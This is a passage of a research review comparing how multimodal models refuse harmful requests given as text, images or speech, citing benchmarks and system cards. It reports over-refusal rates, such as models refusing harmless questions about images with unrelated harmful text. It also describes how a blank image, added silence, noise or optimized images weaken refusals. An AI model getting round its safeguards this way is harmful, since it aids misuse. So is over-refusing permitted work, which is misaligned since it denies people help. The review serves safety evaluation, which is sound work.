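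The three columns contain different requests, so the differences between them aren't paired gaps, even though they appear to match what the attached-encoder explanation predicts. Emu3 refused fewer than 2% of requests overall, so its safe rate in each task mostly reflects how easily the requests lead to a harmful answer. That rate was 17% for typed requests, 54% when the words and picture were both harmful, and 65% when only their combination was. Differences between the sets of requests can therefore change the safe rate by tens of percentage points without any change in refusal.

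Chameleon and Emu3 also couldn't have shown a large safety gap between text and image inputs, because Chameleon refuses nearly every request that includes an image and Emu3 refuses almost nothing. A fair test of joint pretraining needs a model that refuses harmful text requests and still answers ordinary questions about images.

The two DeepSeek-VL models allow a cleaner comparison because they share a design and a text backbone but differ in post-training. Given the same harmful pictures, the Chat version answered 83.3% safely, compared with 33.4% for Base. Post-training covers more than safety, but the encoder didn't prevent a large improvement.

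One result for DeepSeek-VL Chat also fits the encoder explanation. The model gave safe answers to 97.8% of typed requests but only 66.7% of harmful questions paired with a harmless picture. Emu3's rates on those two sets were within 8 points of each other, so the second set doesn't seem much harder. The mere presence of a picture may have weakened DeepSeek-VL Chat's refusals, as it did in LLaVA-1.5.

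### Unified models that began as text models

The paper's main claim is that unifying image understanding and generation damages safety. Its best evidence comes from typed requests, where the researchers could compare several unified models with the text models they were built from.

Qwen2.5-7B gave safe answers to 98.1% of these requests. Among models built on it, Bagel gave safe answers to 51.4%, Tar-7B to 66.0% and Show-o2 to 89.4%. Among smaller models, Tar-1.5B gave safe answers to 87.6% and Harmon to 79.7%. Both were built on a version of Qwen2.5 that gave safe answers to 96.5%. Tar lost more safety in its larger version than in its smaller one, so larger size alone doesn't preserve refusals.

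These requests contain no images, so a misplaced image representation can't be the reason for the unsafe answers. To see what had changed, the researchers measured how each model starts its answer to 630 harmful typed requests. A model assigns a probability *p* to every possible first token, and the entropy

*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*

is low when it strongly favors one token and high when it spreads probability over many. They also added up the probability of tokens that typically open a refusal.

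| Model | Safe answers, typed requests (%) | Entropy of first token | Probability of the likeliest token | Probability of a refusal opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98.1 | 0.10 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Tar-7B | 66.0 | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.17 |
| Bagel | 51.4 | 2.88 | 0.29 | 0.00002 |

The original text model almost always starts with a refusal. In Tar-7B that has become uncommon, and in Bagel it has practically disappeared.

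The researchers suggest that learning to generate varied outputs conflicts with the precision that refusal requires. That might fit Bagel, whose first token has become much less predictable, but it fits Tar-7B poorly. Tar-7B still puts 86% of its probability on one token, and the main change is which token that is. A simpler explanation is that both models had a lot of further training in which they always answered. Lee, Kim and colleagues had found the same kind of loss when they added image understanding to LLaMA-2-Chat, without any image generation. Uni-SafeBench itself notes that current unified models generally get no additional safety training after unification.

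The first token isn't a complete measure of safety. About half of Bagel's answers were safe, even though its first-token probabilities implied that almost none would open with a refusal. Qwen2.5-7B put 94% of its probability on refusal openings, yet the judge recorded explicit refusals for only 27.3% of its answers to typed requests and rated nearly all the rest safe. The judge probably labels many polite refusals as ordinary safe answers, so the benchmark's safe rates are more reliable than its refusal rates. Chameleon's 45.6% refusal rate for typed requests may be too low for the same reason.

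One of the paper's comparisons makes unification look worse than it is. The researchers compare Janus-Pro, which was safe on 63.5% of typed requests, with DeepSeek-VL Chat, which was safe on 97.8%. But DeepSeek-VL Chat had some safety training, whereas Janus-Pro was built from DeepSeek's base language model, which had none. DeepSeek-VL Base, which has the same backbone as Janus-Pro and also had no safety training, was safe on 64.8% of typed requests. It and Janus-Pro were also about a point apart on harmful pictures. With safety training more closely matched, unification seems to have done very little harm to Janus-Pro's safety on these two tasks, although Janus-Pro did 15 points worse on harmful questions about harmless pictures.

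Bagel, Tar, Show-o2, Harmon and Janus-Pro began as language models and learned from images afterward, so none of these results tests joint pretraining. Only two of the nine open unified models in Uni-SafeBench, Chameleon and Emu3, started without a pretrained language model.

### Robustness in newer models

In *FusionAudit*, Zhang and colleagues tested newer open models for a different weakness. They asked 18 models 1,500 questions about charts, documents and other images, then tried to induce mistakes by slightly changing the images' pixels or adding misleading text. They measured the share of originally correct answers that became wrong after at least one alteration.

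On average, the alterations broke 97.0% of correct answers at the lowest of the paper's three levels of nativeness, 88.4% at the middle level and 75.6% at the highest. The same trend appears within one developer's models:

- Qwen2.5-VL-7B: 79.5%
- Qwen3-VL-8B: 73.1%
- Qwen3.5-9B: 59.5%

The larger drop, 13.6 points, came between a model that started as a text model and one whose backbone learned from images during pretraining. The drop looks encouraging for joint training, but its size depends heavily on the test. With a simpler set of alterations, the figures were 54.2%, 46.0% and 43.4%, so the last step lowered the figure by only 2.6 points. Among the 4-billion-parameter versions, the simpler set broke more answers in Qwen3.5 than in Qwen3-VL.

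Gemma 4 E4B doesn't fit the trend. Zhang and colleagues put it at the highest level too, yet the alterations made 88.7% of its correct answers wrong. They describe the trend across levels as only correlational.

More importantly, the audit measures wrong answers, such as misreadings of an altered chart, which don't show whether a model would refuse a harmful request in a picture. Zhang and colleagues say that testing whether models comply with harmful requests would need a different measure.

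They also left out Chameleon, partly because its tokenizer handles text-heavy images poorly. Rando and colleagues tested Chameleon's robustness and found that optimized images could bypass its refusals for most prompts, but that a defense trained only on text stopped most of those images.

### The same requests as text and as images

Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 come closer to what a fair test needs, because both refuse most harmful typed requests and handle images well. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* searched for neurons that support refusal and also tested ten models, including these two, on the same 472 harmful requests in several forms. GPT-4o labeled each answer as a refusal or as compliance.

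In one form, the user typed the harmful request. In two others, the user typed the same neutral instruction each time, asking for detailed steps to perform the activity in the image, so only the image was harmful. The image showed either the request written out as text or a harmful picture related to it.

The table gives refusal rates in percent and the gaps in percentage points. Every answer that isn't a refusal counts as compliance in the gaps. The first six models have attached encoders, and the paper labels the last four natively multimodal.

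| Model | Typed request | Request written in image | Harmful picture | Gap, written request | Gap, harmful picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.7 | 78.8 | 62.1 | 11.9 | 28.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 85.6 | 72.3 | 56.3 | 13.3 | 29.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97.0 | 95.1 | 89.2 | 1.9 | 7.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 97.8 | 97.6 | 88.7 | 0.2 | 9.1 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.3 | 89.2 | 57.8 | 3.1 | 34.5 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 90.9 | 87.1 | 55.4 | 3.8 | 35.5 |
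| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6 | 100.0 | 93.4 | −0.4 | 6.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 98.5 | 93.9 | 50.8 | 4.6 | 47.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 94.5 | 99.5 | 89.1 | −5.0 | 5.4 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 79.2 | 61.7 | 10.4 | 17.5 | 68.8 |

Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3.5-9B are the closest comparison between the designs because they have the same developer and are about the same size. Their gaps are nearly equal, at 1.9 and −0.4 points for written requests and 7.8 and 6.2 points for harmful pictures. A 2-point difference is about nine of the 472 requests. If joint pretraining had an important effect on the gap, this comparison would be a natural place to see it, though Qwen may also have trained both models to refuse harmful images.

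The averages don't favor joint pretraining either. For written requests, the average gap is 5.7 points in the attached-encoder models and 4.2 in the jointly pretrained ones. For harmful pictures, the gap is 24.1 points in the attached-encoder models and 32.0 in the jointly pretrained ones. The 32.0 average is due to two models that reason at length before answering, Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking and GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking. GLM-4.1V's classification as jointly pretrained is also less certain than that of Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, because the paper doesn't say how GLM-4.1V's backbone learned from images.

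Qwen3.5-9B and its thinking variant have the same design, including how images enter the model, but their gaps for harmful pictures are 6.2 and 47.7 points. The difference must therefore come from something later, such as post-training or the reasoning itself. The thinking variant still refused 93.9% of requests written in an image, so it hadn't stopped refusing harmful requests in images altogether.

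Some of the model's extra answers to harmful pictures may be harmless, because the instruction was neutral and a model could respond to a disturbing picture with safe advice. GPT-4o recorded only whether the model refused. In tests on HADES by D'Incà and colleagues, Qwen3-VL and Qwen3.5 refused fewer than two-thirds of requests, but a safety classifier rated more than 91% of their responses safe, so most of the responses that weren't refusals were rated safe. The gaps for harmful pictures in the table are therefore probably larger than the gaps in harmful compliance.

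Requests written in the image are the better test here, because the image contains the same words the user would have typed. On this test, the larger Qwen3-VL models have almost no gap, although their developers attached an encoder to a text model. Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-2B have clear gaps despite broadly the same design. An attached encoder evidently doesn't always cause a large gap.

For all of these results, the researchers chose requests that models usually refuse as text. As in the audit by Yin and colleagues, this choice tends to make the gaps larger. It also limits the comparison to plainly harmful requests, and the two designs might differ more on borderline ones.

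### Pictures added to harmful words

The same study repeated the test with harmful typed requests and various images, a setup similar to the experiment in which a blank picture stopped LLaVA-1.5 from refusing. For most of the newer models, adding an image barely changed the refusal rate. Qwen3.5-9B refused 99.6% of requests without an image, 98.3% with a blank one and 98.1% with a harmful one. Qwen3-VL-8B refused 97.0%, 98.5% and 98.1% in the same three conditions.

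Qwen2.5-VL-7B was an exception. Its refusal rate fell from 90.7% without an image to 85.2% with a blank image and 76.9% with a harmful one. In about half of the cases where the harmful image changed a refusal into an answer, the model mentioned the image before complying. Qwen3-VL-2B's refusal rate rose from 85.6% without an image to 95.6% with a blank one. Both models have attached encoders, so the effect of adding an image can also go in either direction under the same design.

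Joint pretraining might still change how refusal works inside the model, even if the rates are similar. The neuron experiments offer some evidence against a sharp difference between jointly trained models and those with attached encoders. When the researchers disabled the neurons that support refusals of typed requests, refusals of harmful pictures with neutral words fell by 20 points on average, including 14.5 points in Qwen3-VL-8B, 32.7 in Qwen3.5-9B and 26.4 in Gemma 4 31B. Both kinds of model seem to use some of the same neurons to refuse harmful text and harmful pictures. The larger effects in Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 might mean that they share more of these neurons between text and pictures, but refusals also fell by 25.6 points in Qwen3-VL-32B, which has an attached encoder.

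Qwen3.5's clearest advantage over Qwen3-VL is in over-refusal. When researchers paired harmless questions with images containing unrelated harmful text, Qwen3-VL-8B refused 42.9% of the questions and Qwen3.5-9B refused 10.6%. Qwen3.5-9B still refused every request that was about the harmful text, so it was better at recognizing when the text in the image was relevant. Joint pretraining could be the reason, but Gemma 4 31B refused 32.1% of the harmless questions, more than the 18.3% refused by InternVL3.5-14B, which has an attached encoder.

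None of these studies tested Llama 4, Kimi K2.5 (an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI) or Gemma 4 12B, the version without an encoder. Running the 472 requests on Gemma 4 12B and Gemma 4 31B would hold safety training closer to constant than any comparison between Qwen3-VL and Qwen3.5 can, though the Gemma models wouldn't be perfectly matched.

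## Speech models with similar designs and different gaps

Qwen3-VL and Qwen3.5 learned from images in different ways but have nearly the same refusal gap. In contrast, the speech models Qwen2-Audio and LLaMA-Omni both connect the same audio encoder to an already trained language model, but their gaps between typed and spoken requests differ widely. Qwen2-Audio has almost no gap, while LLaMA-Omni has one of almost 50 points. This suggests that attaching an encoder is not enough to cause a large gap.

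### Continuous features and discrete tokens

Sound reaches a language model either as continuous features or as discrete tokens.

Continuous features are vectors that reach the language model through an encoder and a connector, as pictures do in LLaVA-1.5. Alibaba's Qwen2-Audio, for example, receives 25 such vectors per second from a Whisper-family encoder, according to *JALMBench*, a safety benchmark for speech models (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2025).

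Discrete audio tokens, like the image tokens in Chameleon, are entries from a fixed list. Each one represents a short stretch of sound. *GLM-4-Voice* (Zeng, Du and colleagues, 2024) describes a tokenizer that produces 12.5 tokens per second at 175 bits per second, so each token carries 14 bits, enough to identify one of 16,384 entries.

A model that treats speech and text alike, as discrete tokens, can still have learned speech only after text pretraining. Zeng and colleagues started from a text model, GLM-4-9B-Base, and trained it on 1 trillion more tokens, mostly documents that interleave speech with text. In *Spirit LM*, Nguyen, Muller and colleagues (2024) started from Llama 2 and continued its training on text, speech, and sentences that switch between the two partway through. Qwen3-VL likewise added images after text pretraining.

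GLM-4-Voice also uses an encoder. To make its tokenizer, the developers inserted a layer into Whisper-large-v3 that rounds its vectors to the nearest entry in a list, then fine-tuned the result on transcription. Qwen2-Audio and LLaMA-Omni use an encoder from the same version of Whisper. Continuous input doesn't require an encoder, since Gemma 4 12B takes in projected slices of raw sound. We can therefore infer little about when a model began learning from sound from whether it uses continuous or discrete audio.

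### Typed and spoken requests in twelve models

Most of *JALMBench* concerns attacks, but it also includes a comparison without them. Peng and colleagues collected 246 harmful requests from four existing datasets and converted them to speech with a synthetic American voice. GPT-4o scored every answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and a score of 4 or more counted as compliance. People checked 180 of these scores, including some for attacks, and disagreed with three.

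The table gives harmful compliance in percent and the gap in percentage points.

| Model | Audio input | Typed | Spoken | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-Omni | Continuous | 9.6 | 58.9 | 49.3 |
| VITA-1.0 | Continuous | 12.6 | 41.5 | 28.9 |
| Freeze-Omni | Continuous | 9.8 | 13.0 | 3.2 |
| DiVA | Continuous | 5.3 | 7.7 | 2.4 |
| VITA-1.5 | Continuous | 12.6 | 14.6 | 2.0 |
| Qwen2-Audio | Continuous | 6.9 | 7.3 | 0.4 |
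| SALMONN | Continuous | 38.2 | 38.6 | 0.4 |
| GLM-4-Voice | Discrete | 18.7 | 19.5 | 0.8 |
| SpeechGPT | Discrete | 29.8 | 20.7 | −9.1 |
| Spirit LM | Discrete | 56.1 | 27.2 | −28.9 |
| GPT-4o-Audio | Not disclosed | 0.8 | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 | Not disclosed | 4.1 | 5.7 | 1.6 |
| Average | | 17.0 | 21.5 | 4.5 |

Hardly any of these models has a gap close to the average of 4.5 points. Eight of the twelve have gaps of 0.4 to 3.2 points, or one to eight requests out of 246. GPT-4o-Audio, for instance, complied with two typed requests and eight spoken ones. Without LLaMA-Omni and VITA-1.0, the average gap would be slightly negative.

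Peng and colleagues attribute the two large negative gaps to poor understanding of speech, so the gaps don't indicate good safety. On spoken questions with four possible answers, Spirit LM chose correctly 9.7% of the time and SpeechGPT 3.3%, well below the 25% expected from guessing.

### The same encoder with and without a gap

LLaMA-Omni and Qwen2-Audio both connect the Whisper-large-v3 encoder to an already trained language model. When requests were spoken instead of written, LLaMA-Omni's compliance rose from 9.6% to 58.9%, while Qwen2-Audio's rose from 6.9% to 7.3%, a difference of one request. So an attached continuous encoder doesn't determine the size of the gap.

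These two models have different backbones, but LLaMA-Omni's gap also differs from that of DiVA, which uses the same version of Whisper and a Llama 3 model of the same size, 8 billion parameters. DiVA's gap is 2.4 points. The most likely reasons for the difference are therefore the connector and the training. Zeng and colleagues describe LLaMA-Omni as an existing language model fine-tuned on spoken dialogues. If those dialogues nearly always contained answers, the model may have learned to answer spoken requests in general. Peng and colleagues describe DiVA's method as distillation, in which a model learns to reproduce another model's behavior. Training a model to respond to speech as another model responds to text could carry over refusals too.

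VITA, an open model that also handles images and video, shows that a developer can greatly reduce the gap while keeping an attached encoder. Versions 1.0 and 1.5 have the same general type of audio encoder, but the gap fell from 28.9 points to 2.0. The backbone also changed, from a version of Mixtral to Qwen2-7B-Instruct, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from audio training.

Freeze-Omni also uses Qwen2-7B-Instruct. According to the *Step-Audio 2 Technical Report* (2025), Freeze-Omni's developers froze the language model's parameters while training the rest. As with Phi-4-Multimodal, changes to the backbone therefore can't explain any difference between typed and spoken requests. Freeze-Omni's gap of 3.2 points suggests that an encoder and connector can deliver speech in a form that triggers most of the refusals a text model has already learned.

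Someone who blames the encoder could reply that LLaMA-Omni's connector works badly, and there is some evidence for that. Peng and colleagues projected the last layer's activations onto two dimensions. LLaMA-Omni's typed requests separated by harm, but its spoken requests, harmful or harmless, fell into one cluster. In Qwen2-Audio, spoken requests separated too. But last-layer activations partly reflect the answer the model is about to give, so a model that answers nearly everything might show a single cluster for that reason alone. And if some connectors work well, the problem is how developers train the connection, not that they attach an encoder.

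LLaMA-Omni, both versions of VITA, Freeze-Omni, SALMONN and GPT-4o-Audio require audio input, so Peng and colleagues added one second of silence to every typed request. LLaMA-Omni still refused most typed requests, so the presence of an audio signal alone can't explain why it complied with 58.9% of the spoken ones. The synthetic voice can't explain it either, because compliance stayed between 56.5% and 68.0% with other English voices, including those of six human speakers.

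Aloufi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* that safety depends closely on how a model takes in sound. They tested Qwen2-Audio and Phi-4-Multimodal, which both take in sound as continuous features, with 1,400 harmful requests. When the requests were spoken, safety fell by about 31% in Qwen2-Audio and 22% in Phi-4-Multimodal. These are relative declines, and the gaps in percentage points must be smaller because each model complied with only 10% or 11% of the spoken requests it understood.

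They suggest that the two models' different connectors contributed to the difference, but they didn't test this by changing only the connector. Microsoft also trained Phi-4-Multimodal on spoken refusals, which might be why its decline was smaller.

### Whether discrete tokens are safer

Peng and colleagues conclude that unified designs based on audio tokens are the most promising way to build robust speech models. Their main evidence is GLM-4-Voice, which complied with typed and spoken requests at almost the same rate and had overlapping activations for the two. They contrast it with LLaMA-Omni and treat Qwen2-Audio as a continuous model whose developers corrected the problem.

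The 19.5% rate for GLM-4-Voice's spoken requests is doubtful, because the same paper elsewhere reports 26.4% for the same recordings. The higher figure seems more likely to be right, since the rates for the other English voices were between 24.8% and 32.5%. With 26.4%, GLM-4-Voice's gap would be 7.7 points, larger than those of five of the seven continuous models, and the average spoken rate for all twelve models would be 22.1%.

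Even if 19.5% is correct, Qwen2-Audio has an equally small gap and complies less often in both modalities. The other two token models don't support the argument either. Spirit LM had the highest typed compliance of any model in the benchmark, at 56.1%. Tokens probably didn't cause this, because Spirit LM is a base model, and Nguyen and colleagues say that developers should give it safety training before deploying it to users. But the result shows that a token-based design provides no safety by itself.

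The comparison also can't separate the effect of the tokens from the effect of the training that came with them. GLM-4-Voice's developers trained it on a trillion tokens, with speech and text closely interleaved. That training might have aligned the two modalities just as well with continuous features. To test this, a laboratory could train two copies of a language model on the same interleaved data, one with Whisper's vectors rounded to tokens and one with the vectors unrounded, and then give both the same safety training.

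Peng and colleagues' explanations involve training as much as design. In one passage they attribute LLaMA-Omni's high compliance with spoken requests to insufficient safety training for audio, and in another to its architecture. They suggest that architectural improvements might explain Qwen2-Audio's small gap, but their example, a joint alignment objective, is a training choice.

### Two generations of Qwen audio models

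Qwen2-Audio's gap was much larger in an earlier test. In *Audio Is the Achilles' Heel*, Yang, Qu and colleagues (2024) compared Qwen2-Audio and its predecessor, Qwen-Audio, with Qwen-7B-Chat, which they identify as the backbone of both. They asked 350 harmful questions five times each and used Llama Guard 3 to judge the answers. The table gives the percentage of attempts that produced a harmful answer.

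| Input | Qwen-7B-Chat | Qwen-Audio | Qwen2-Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed question | 2.2 | 7.5 | 6.6 |
| Typed question, with an instruction to give detailed steps | 7.1 | 19.5 | 10.9 |
| Spoken question, with the same instruction typed | – | 56.7 | 28.1 |
| Spoken question alone | – | – | 10.1 |

In the first row, both audio models complied with typed questions more often than their backbone did. This is the same kind of loss that Lee, Kim and colleagues found after training LLaMA-2-Chat on images, and it isn't part of the refusal gap.

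The second and third rows use the same instruction, so the difference between them is a safety gap. It was 37 points in Qwen-Audio and 17 in Qwen2-Audio. Both models use a Whisper encoder and, if Yang and colleagues are right, the same backbone, so Alibaba more than halved the gap without changing the basic design.

Most of Qwen2-Audio's remaining gap depended on the typed instruction. Without it, the model complied with 10.1% of spoken questions and 6.6% of typed ones, a gap of 3.5 points. Adding the instruction raised compliance by 18 points for spoken questions but only 4 for typed ones. Evidently, a model can refuse spoken requests fairly well and still fail when they are combined with harmless typed text. The 3.5-point gap without the instruction is much closer to the 0.4 points in *JALMBench*.

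The paper's main result is an average safety drop of 45 points for the two Qwen models. This is the audio models' rate of harmful answers to spoken questions minus the backbone's rate on typed ones, so it combines the loss of typed refusals from backbone to audio model with the refusal gap between typed and spoken questions. A question also counts as answered if any of the five attempts produced a harmful answer. For both reasons, the 45 points shouldn't be read as a refusal gap.

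Yang and colleagues also tested Gemini 1.5 Pro, which gave harmful answers in fewer than 0.5% of attempts with any of these inputs. They suggest this might be because Google trained the model on several modalities from scratch, but say they can't verify this. Google also runs a separate safety filter, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of joint pretraining.

### Natural voices, noise and silence

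Developers rarely publish the evidence needed to settle these questions. *Safety and Fairness Gaps in Speech Models Across Languages* (Savoldi, Papi and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 38 speech models that can follow open-ended instructions. The documentation for only 11 of them described safety tests, and only three of those tests covered a language other than English.

The RedVox benchmark was built to supply some of the missing evidence. In English, French, German, Italian and Spanish, 52 volunteer researchers recorded requests concerning dangerous or criminal acts and stereotypes about social groups. Only half of the volunteers agreed to the release of their recordings, so the published results use 3,414 entries and 26 voices.

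Savoldi and colleagues tested eight models with three kinds of input:

- a harmful typed request with no audio;
- the same typed request with six seconds of silence or background noise;
- a recording of the harmful part, followed by a short typed question such as a request for advice.

GPT-5.5 labeled the answers. An unsafe answer helps with the request or endorses it, and a controversial one is harmful only in some contexts. An answer is safe by accident if it is harmless only because the model misunderstood the request. The table gives results in percent for all inputs that included audio. The remaining answers were safe.

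| Model | Unsafe | Controversial | Safe by accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-realtime-2 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 9.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.6 | 9.9 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.1 | 13.2 | 0.3 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 3.4 | 7.5 | 1.3 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 5.4 | 12.4 | 2.8 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 10.9 | 13.6 | 3.5 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 16.1 | 16.8 | 4.8 |
| Voxtral | 21.9 | 18.4 | 0.8 |

OpenAI's GPT-realtime-2 gave the fewest problematic answers (unsafe or controversial), but its answers were safe by accident more than twice as often as they were problematic, so some of its apparent safety comes from misunderstanding. The controversial category is also the least reliable. Human reviewers agreed with only half of the judge's controversial labels, although the judge rarely confused clearly safe answers with unsafe ones.

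These percentages measure overall safety, and the gap appears when the inputs are compared. In most of the open models, problematic answers were least common with text alone, more common when silence or noise accompanied the text, and most common when the harmful part was spoken. For Voxtral, an open model from the French company Mistral, adding harmless audio to the same typed words raised the share of problematic answers by up to 20 percentage points. Qwen3-Omni was largely unaffected, and only one of the three harmless sounds raised its rate.

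Savoldi and colleagues also estimated how each kind of input changes the odds of a problematic answer (the chance of getting one divided by the chance of not getting one). Compared with text alone, the odds were about 1.7 times as high with silence, 1.5 to 1.6 times with noise, and 2.6 times with speech. At these odds, a model that gives problematic answers to 10% of typed requests would give them to about 16% with silence added and 23% with speech. Silence alone would produce about half of the increase seen with speech.

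Adding silence is a slightly better test of cause than using spoken requests, because it adds audio without changing anything else. The spoken requests also split the content between a recording and a typed question, and Yang and colleagues' results with Qwen2-Audio show that such a split can raise compliance by itself. RedVox contains no fully spoken requests because the researchers expected models to misunderstand more of them.

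### What the effect of silence shows

Silence is the audio counterpart of the blank picture that stopped LLaVA-1.5 from refusing. The model still receives the full request as text, so it can't have missed the harm by mishearing. Poor recognition of harmful speech therefore can't be the whole cause of the gap in models like Voxtral, because the presence of audio changes how they respond to words they would otherwise refuse.

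The encoder explanation predicts this, because even silence adds vectors to the input. Yang and colleagues saw a corresponding shift in the activations of Qwen-Audio and Qwen2-Audio, which moved abruptly to a new region when any length of silence was added. In SALMONN-7B, the activations drifted gradually as the silence grew longer, and compliance barely changed.

The training explanation also predicts this. If almost every training example with audio ended in a helpful answer, a model could learn to answer whenever audio is present. Phi-4-Multimodal's training may have had a narrower omission. The audio in its refusal examples contained only voices, so those examples would not have taught it to refuse a typed request that came with silence or background noise.

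Qwen3-Omni suggests that audio vectors don't always weaken refusals. If it uses an attached encoder for sound, as its successor Qwen3.5-Omni does, then a model with such an encoder can largely ignore irrelevant sound. Qwen3-Omni's documentation describes no safety training, while Phi-4-Multimodal's does, so the amount of safety training developers describe doesn't predict how much audio weakens refusals either. Alibaba may have done safety training without reporting it.

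LLaMA-Omni seems to fail differently from Voxtral. It refused most typed requests that came with silence and complied with most spoken ones, so its problem is how it handles the content of speech. A correction that cancels the general effect of audio, like the one CMRM applies to images, might help Voxtral but do little for LLaMA-Omni.

Differences between languages also hint at the cause. In RedVox, 5.1% of answers were unsafe in English and 10.0% in the other languages. Silence, noise or speech also raised the odds of a problematic answer more in other languages than in English, by a further factor of 1.3 to 2.7, although not all of these estimates were statistically significant.

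*JALMBench* reports the opposite pattern for overall compliance, which averaged 22.1% for spoken English and between 6.5% and 18.9% for nine other languages. Peng and colleagues suspect that the models had too little training data in those nine languages. They didn't test typed requests in those languages, so their results don't show whether the gap between text and speech changed.

A model's architecture is the same whichever language a person speaks, so the larger effect of audio in languages other than English must come from what the encoder, connector and language model learned. This points to training rather than design as the cause. The comparison between languages doesn't show whether the missing training was in refusing requests or in understanding speech.

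## What developers' own safety reports show

Developers could settle much of this dispute because they know how they built their models and what safety training they used, and they can test a model with its filters switched off. They publish some of this information in system cards (Google calls them model cards), which describe a new model's tests and safeguards. The GPT-4o card is the most useful for this question because OpenAI tested the same requests in typed and spoken form.

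### Typed and spoken requests in GPT-4o

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes a model trained "end-to-end across text, vision, and audio", in which one neural network processes every input and output. OpenAI also says that pretraining covered both text and voice, so the model probably learned from audio before its safety training. End-to-end training alone wouldn't prove that OpenAI pretrained GPT-4o jointly, because a developer could start from a text model and then train the whole network end to end. The credits name people who led work on encoders, but OpenAI doesn't say whether these are tokenizers like Chameleon's or networks more like CLIP.

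To test GPT-4o's safety with spoken requests, OpenAI converted its existing typed requests to speech with its own voice synthesizer. GPT-4o answered aloud, and an automated classifier scored a transcript of each answer. The model avoided unsafe answers to 95% of the typed requests and 93% of the spoken ones. It answered 81% of harmless typed requests and 82% of harmless spoken ones, so over-refusal was also nearly the same.

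An appendix gives different figures for what seems to be a broader version of the test, in which GPT-4o avoided unsafe answers to 99% of typed requests and 100% of spoken ones. OpenAI doesn't explain why the results differ or say how many requests it used. If the first test had 200 requests, a 2-point gap would amount to four extra unsafe answers, which could easily be chance. Peng and colleagues found a similar gap of 2.5 points in their independent test of GPT-4o-Audio.

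The spoken condition changed the output as well as the input, so this isn't quite the refusal gap. A model might comply more often when the request is spoken but refuse more often when it answers aloud, and the two effects could cancel out. To separate them, OpenAI would have had to test spoken requests with written answers too.

OpenAI concludes that the safety training for text output "successfully carried over to audio output". That may be right, but OpenAI also post-trained the model on audio, using a diverse set of voices to make it behave the same way for different speakers and teaching it to refuse some requests that arise only with sound. The small gap between text and audio therefore doesn't show that refusal training on text alone would have been enough.

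The requests specific to sound are better evidence of what joint training does by itself. OpenAI wanted GPT-4o to refuse to identify people from their voices, except when the recording's content identified them. An early version refused 83% of the requests it should have refused, and the released version refused 98%. OpenAI also wanted the model to refuse questions such as how intelligent a speaker is, but to give a hedged answer about the speaker's accent. The early version responded correctly to 60% of these questions, and the released version to 84%.

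If the early version already had the final design, processing sound and text in one network did not produce all the refusals OpenAI wanted, and post-training had to add the rest. This supports the training explanation, but only for a narrow kind of request. Ordinary text safety training has few examples about recognizing voices, so the model may have had little to transfer to audio.

The main test may also have overstated GPT-4o's safety, because it used clean synthetic speech. OpenAI reports "anecdotal evidence" that background noise, echoes, poor sound quality and interruptions made the model less safe. Savoldi and colleagues later measured a similar effect in other models when they added noise or silence to typed requests. OpenAI tested 27 English voice samples from speakers in many countries and found no overall difference in safety between voices, so noise seems more of a concern than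 accent.

OpenAI runs a separate moderation model on transcripts of what the user and GPT-4o say, and blocks answers if it detects harmful content. The card doesn't state whether this filter was active when typed and spoken requests were compared. A footnote to the over-refusal result mentions conversations being disconnected unnecessarily, which suggests it may have been. If so, the 2-point gap reflects the whole system rather than the model alone.

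### Image requests in GPT-5.6 and GPT-6

OpenAI has published more detailed image results for its later models, but without a matching typed version of each request. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), from July, covers a family of three models, of which Sol is the largest. *GPT-5.6* (2026) covers an August update for ChatGPT. Both cards describe where the training data came from and how it was filtered, but not how images enter the model.

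The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers from GPT-5.6 Sol in the four categories that OpenAI tested with both text and images. Each percentage is 100% minus the corresponding safety score in the two cards.

| Category | Text, July | Images, July | Text, August | Images, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 1.8 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Extremism | 3.8 | 2.5 | 9.4 | 5.0 |
| Self-harm | 5.5 | 1.1 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
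| Sexual content | 5.2 | 1.4 | 8.6 | 1.4 |

In seven of the eight comparisons, GPT-5.6 gave fewer unsafe answers when the request included an image. This is probably because the text test is harder than the image test, so the results don't show that the model is safer with images. OpenAI built the text test from real conversations in which earlier models had given poor answers, because its older tests had become too easy. The image test dates from the release of ChatGPT agent, an earlier product, and its scores are mostly close to the maximum.

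The image test also combines pictures with typed words. OpenAI doesn't say how often the words alone reveal the harm. If they often do, the model could refuse many requests without understanding the picture. Hu and colleagues found this kind of leakage in public benchmarks.

Changes within each test are more informative than differences between the tests. The August card includes three versions of GPT-5.5 Instant, which Sol replaced in ChatGPT. Between the original version and an update in June, the rate of unsafe answers about self-harm fell from 15.6% to 6.3% with text and from 13.2% to 6.2% with images. Since these were updates to an existing model, the improvement probably came from post-training. It was about equal for both kinds of input, whatever mixture of text and image examples OpenAI used.

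Between July and August, the share of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers about self-harm that were unsafe rose from 1.1% to 7.7% with images, but only from 5.5% to 6.6% with text. OpenAI ran the August tests at the lowest reasoning setting available to users, so less reasoning may have made the model less safe with images. That would be the opposite of what happened with Qwen3.5-9B, whose thinking variant refused far fewer harmful pictures than the ordinary version. But the August model was also a new version, and OpenAI warns that scores from different cards are generally not comparable because its tests and graders change.

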